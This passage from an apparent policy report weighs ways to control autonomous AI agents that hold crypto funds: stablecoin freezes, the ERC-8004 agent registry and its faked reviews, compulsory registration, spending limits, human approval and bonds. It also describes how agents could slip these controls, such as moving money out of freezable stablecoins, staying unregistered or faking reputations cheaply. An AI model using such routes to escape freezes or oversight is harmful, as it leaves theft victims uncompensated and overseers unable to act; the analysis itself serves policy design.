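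Elem and Talmon observe that the discretion Circle reserves in its terms raises questions of legitimacy for people who treat a stablecoin as neutral money. If freezes become common, those people may move to other assets, and so may agents. In the formula, such a move can cancel the benefit of wider freezing. If the chance of a freeze doubles from 10% to 20% and the second agent cuts its USDC holdings from 60% to 30%, issuer reach stays at 3.5%.

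Freezing faster after a confirmed theft has less of this drawback, because it reduces the share of funds that escapes without lowering the standard of evidence. But haste can still lead to mistaken freezes, as it did after the Binance theft.

### Registration, human approval and bonds

A register of agents could solve the identification problem if agents used it honestly. There is already a voluntary one, ERC-8004, which started on Ethereum in January 2026. Its designers meant it to help agents decide whom to trust, not to help anyone freeze money. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined every registration on three chains up to 13 May:

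| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a working service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Share of reviewers that look like coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | 5.5 cents | 0.4 cents | 0.3 cents |

By these figures, only about 12,000 of the 173,000 registered agents, or 7%, had a working service. An agent that names a new payment wallet has to prove with a signature that it controls the wallet, so nobody can register a stranger's address. That requirement would suit a compulsory register. But this register doesn't verify the owner's identity, the owner can sell the registration as a token, and an unregistered agent can still pay and be paid.

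Hu and Fangting's fictional standard would make registration compulsory, and they look for ways to attack it. For example, someone could bribe the witnesses who certify deaths and inherit the agents of an owner who is still alive. Each new safeguard adds another official to a system whose builders wanted to avoid them. It also makes a false identity, such as that of an invented owner, more valuable.

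Marino and Juels propose spending limits, wallets that need a person's signature as well as the agent's, monitoring, and proof of human approval for unusual payments. They want these controls to apply only to agents, so that other crypto users will accept them. Agent-only controls are practical today for wallets from a provider. They are harder to apply to an agent with its own key, because somebody would first have to know that the wallet belongs to an agent.

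Sellers could accept payments only from wallets that a provider has labelled and can suspend. An unlabelled agent would then lose customers and suppliers without anyone having to find it. But people who hold their own keys would be unlabelled too, and would have to identify themselves or go elsewhere.

Qu and colleagues suggest giving an independent agent a limited legal identity, so that a court could fine it, freeze its funds and require it to carry insurance or post a bond. They would also keep the people who launch or profit from the agent liable, because otherwise a developer could use it to avoid responsibility. This would give courts a defendant they now lack, but only for agents that come forward.

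A bond looks the most promising of these ideas for agents that want to do business openly. A cloud host could require an agent to deposit $5,000 with a regulated company before renting it a server, and the company could use that money to pay a victim. It wouldn't have to trace the agent's other wallets or act before the agent moved the money, and the bond would work even if the agent held the rest of its money in bitcoin. However, only the deposit would be at stake, and the host would have to require it even when a competitor didn't.
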